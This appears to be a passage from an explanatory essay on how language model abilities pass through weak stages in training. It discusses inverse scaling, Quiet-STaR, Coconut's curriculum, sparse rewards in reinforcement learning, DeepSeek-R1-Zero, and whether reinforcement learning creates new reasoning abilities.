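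Because Michaelov and Bergen chose tasks already known for inverse scaling, their results cannot show how common such declines are. They do show that a task score can get worse while the training loss improves within the same run. The decline is a problem for anyone who wants to use the model at that stage, but it is not a valley for gradient descent. Training lowers the loss on text, and people rarely misquote proverbs on purpose in text, so learning a proverb lowers the average loss even if it ruins the score on this task.

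Much of this decline has disappeared in later models. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 on nine of the contest's tasks, varying how long the models reasoned rather than how large they were. Scores mostly stayed level or rose with longer reasoning, and most models were almost perfect on two of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 did somewhat worse on the altered quotations when it reasoned longer. Longer reasoning also lowered scores on other tasks, which the researchers had designed themselves.

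Smaller models also still do better than larger ones on some questions. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found 115 problems out of 1,485 on which models with up to 10 billion weights beat models with at least 70 billion, scoring 66.1 percent against 41.5 percent. The researchers picked out these problems because small models did better on them, which makes the size of the gap less impressive.

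*On the Limits of Scale* (2026) examined 375 cases in which a smaller model that handles images and text had beaten a larger one. When both models wrote out their reasoning, the smaller model's median lead fell from 8 to 0 on the study's net measure. The lead reversed in 101 cases but stayed at 5 or more in 96. Some of the change may be due to chance, since the cases were chosen because the smaller model led. The 96 cases suggest that reasoning does not remove every disadvantage of size, but they are a minority of all the study's comparisons and mostly involve tasks such as judging spatial relations across several images.

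### Learning to think before predicting

Some abilities would raise the training loss if a model used them too early. A language model normally predicts each token immediately. In *Quiet-STaR*, Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024) trained one to write a short private thought after every token and use it to predict what came next. They started from Mistral 7B, which had never seen text interrupted in this way. Its first thoughts were unhelpful and worsened the predictions that relied on them.

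They got round this with a small extra network that decides how much each thought counts. It produces a weight w, and the model combines two sets of scores for the possible next tokens:

final score = w · (score after the thought) + (1 − w) · (score without the thought)

Suppose there are only two possible next words. If the model generates no thought, it gives the correct word a probability of 0.5. An early, confused thought lowers this to 0.2, and a later, useful one raises it to 0.8. The loss is −ln of the final probability.

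| Quality of the thought | Weight on the thought | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Confused | 1 | 1.61 |
| Confused | 0.1 | 0.76 |
| Either | 0 | 0.69 |
| Useful | 0.5 | 0.41 |
| Useful | 1 | 0.22 |

A model that had to rely on its thoughts would start at a loss of 1.61 and score worse than an ordinary model until its thoughts improved. With an adjustable weight, its loss can stay close to 0.69 in the meantime. But a weight of exactly 0 would turn the valley into a plateau. Zelikman and colleagues point out that even a perfect thought would then have no effect on the prediction, so training would get no signal that it was good. The weight has to be above 0 for training to identify which thoughts work, and this raises the loss slightly, for example to the 0.76 in the table.

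The training signal for the thoughts also makes the early stage easier. For each position the model writes several thoughts, and training scores each one by

reward = ln p − ln p̄

where p is the probability that the model gives to the next few words of the real text after that thought, and p̄ is the average over all the thoughts at that position. A thought therefore has to beat the other thoughts, not the prediction without any thought. If two confused thoughts lead to probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3, training encourages the second, although 0.5 was available without thinking at all. This gives the ability a way to improve while it is still harmful.

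After training on technical web pages, the model's score on GSM8K rose from 5.9 to 10.9 percent, and its score on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose from 36.3 to 47.2 percent, without any training on those tests. Longer thoughts gave larger gains. On ordinary text the average improvement was slight, because most words need no thought and the thoughts mostly helped with words that are hard to predict. Some test scores eventually fell with further training.

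When the researchers removed the adjustable weight and made every prediction come after a thought, the model quickly learned to ignore its thoughts, and neither test score improved. Ignoring the thoughts was an easy way to undo the damage they did, but it led away from useful thinking. This is good evidence that the extra network mattered, though only for one model that had already been trained on a lot of text. Zelikman and colleagues did not try the method on a model trained from scratch.

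*Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) later added staged training that goes from easier to harder forms of reasoning. The last stage uses reinforcement learning to return the model to ordinary prediction without written thoughts.

### Reasoning without words

Coconut, a model built by Hao and colleagues, does part of its reasoning without writing anything. A language model normally turns its internal state into a word and takes that word as its next input. Coconut feeds the internal state back in directly, so it can pass on information that no single word expresses. In a puzzle about finding a route through linked statements, these states could represent several possible next steps at once, whereas writing out a solution means choosing one.

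The model did not learn to use such states when the researchers trained it by gradient descent on the finished task from the start. It did learn with a curriculum, a series of training stages that get harder. The model first trained on complete written solutions. In the next stage, the researchers replaced the first written step with internal states, then the first two steps, and so on. At every stage, they calculated the loss only on the remaining text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K and on two sets of logic problems.

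| Training | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only, no reasoning | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |
| Internal states from the start | 14.4 | 52.4 | 76.1 |
| Internal states, introduced in stages | 34.1 | 99.8 | 97.0 |
| Same stages, but no internal states | 21.6 | 99.9 | 95.5 |
| Written reasoning throughout | 42.9 | 98.8 | 77.5 |

The search in the second row seems to have got stuck, since the model had the same design and final task as in the third row. On ProntoQA, the unused ability even lowered the score substantially. But these are test scores, and the direct run might have fitted its training answers well without generalizing. The staged run also had more to learn from, because only it saw the written solutions.

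The fourth row separates the effect of the stages from that of the internal states. On the logic problems, the stages alone account for nearly all of the improvement. On GSM8K, the internal states raised the score from 21.6 to 34.1 percent, though written reasoning still did better.

Researchers still use stages for this purpose. *Latent Reasoning in Continuous Space for Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) explains that introducing every internal step at once makes training unstable, because the model gets no direct training signal for what those steps should contain. Its training method therefore adds the steps one at a time, so that each new step builds on others that already work. The intermediate tasks serve the same purpose as the simpler logic functions in Avida.

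### A reward that nobody earns

The same difficulty arises in reinforcement learning. A model typically makes several attempts at a problem, and a program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. An attempt that goes wrong only in the last line therefore gets the same reward as nonsense. In DeepSeek's version, training makes an attempt more likely if its reward is above the average for that problem and less likely if it is below. When every attempt fails, every reward equals the average of 0, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

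The chance of at least one success in m attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^m, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds. With 16 attempts, this is 93 percent if p is 0.156 but 0.0016 percent if p is one in a million. In the second case, the landscape is a plateau for nearly all of training.

Pretraining on human text moves a model off that plateau. On a problem with ten steps and 50 possible moves at each, random moves succeed about once in 10^17 attempts. A pretrained model that chooses the right move 80 percent of the time would succeed about once in nine attempts, which gives reinforcement learning plenty of successes to learn from.

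DeepSeek described DeepSeek-R1-Zero in January 2025. The developers applied reinforcement learning to a large pretrained model without first showing the model worked examples of the reasoning they wanted. It solved 15.6 percent of the 2024 AIME problems at the start of this training and 71.0 percent at the end. The score rose over thousands of training steps, with small fluctuations but no long initial decline. The model's written reasoning also grew longer, although no one had asked for that.

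R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed several languages, since the reward depended mainly on correct answers. A developer who judged the model by its prose would have seen a decline even as its mathematics steadily improved. DeepSeek trained its successor, R1, on a small set of readable examples before reinforcement learning and added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced accuracy.

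### New abilities or better selection

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training creates abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) concludes that current methods produce no fundamentally new patterns of reasoning, and that trained models stay within the limits of the models they started from. It suggests that the methods may explore too little, or that models need longer exchanges with an environment to have really new experiences.

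*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports this for easy problems with a small experiment. The researchers found 29 GSM8K problems that a math model with 1.5 billion weights got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model then tried each one 64 times. On average, 23.5 percent of attempts succeeded, and the model solved every problem at least once. It could apparently already solve these problems before the training, though a correct final number can also come from faulty reasoning, and grade-school problems leave little room for new methods. Much of the benefit of a short training run came from better formatting of the answers. Longer training also modestly improved the reasoning itself.

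*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite for training that orders problems by difficulty. Starting with short problems can help when a model is able to do each step of a long problem but rarely gets them all right in one attempt. For example, a model that gets each step right half the time solves a three-step problem in 12.5 percent of attempts and a ten-step problem in 0.1 percent. It would probably never solve the longer problem in 64 attempts, so it would seem to lack the ability. If practice on short problems raises its success at each step to 80 percent, it solves the long one in 11 percent of attempts.

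The two sides may therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so "new" can only mean too rare to turn up in practice. Selection among existing solutions can extend what a model does if each success makes the next kind of success more likely. It stops working when solving easier problems doesn't make a solution to the harder one more likely.

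### Who paid for the weak stage

None of these cases shows gradient descent escaping a local optimum of a fixed loss. For written reasoning and negated questions, training did not optimize the scores that fell. It reduced the loss on human text, which kept developing these abilities through the weak stage. Quiet-STaR avoided most of its dip because the model could give bad thoughts little weight. Coconut changed the training task in stages, which is a step in the outer search. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning started from a model that had already learned the difficult first part in pretraining.

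Training on human text can reward an ability while it is still weak only if people already write about that ability. The weak form of any other ability might lower every score in use, or be rewarded too rarely for training to strengthen it.
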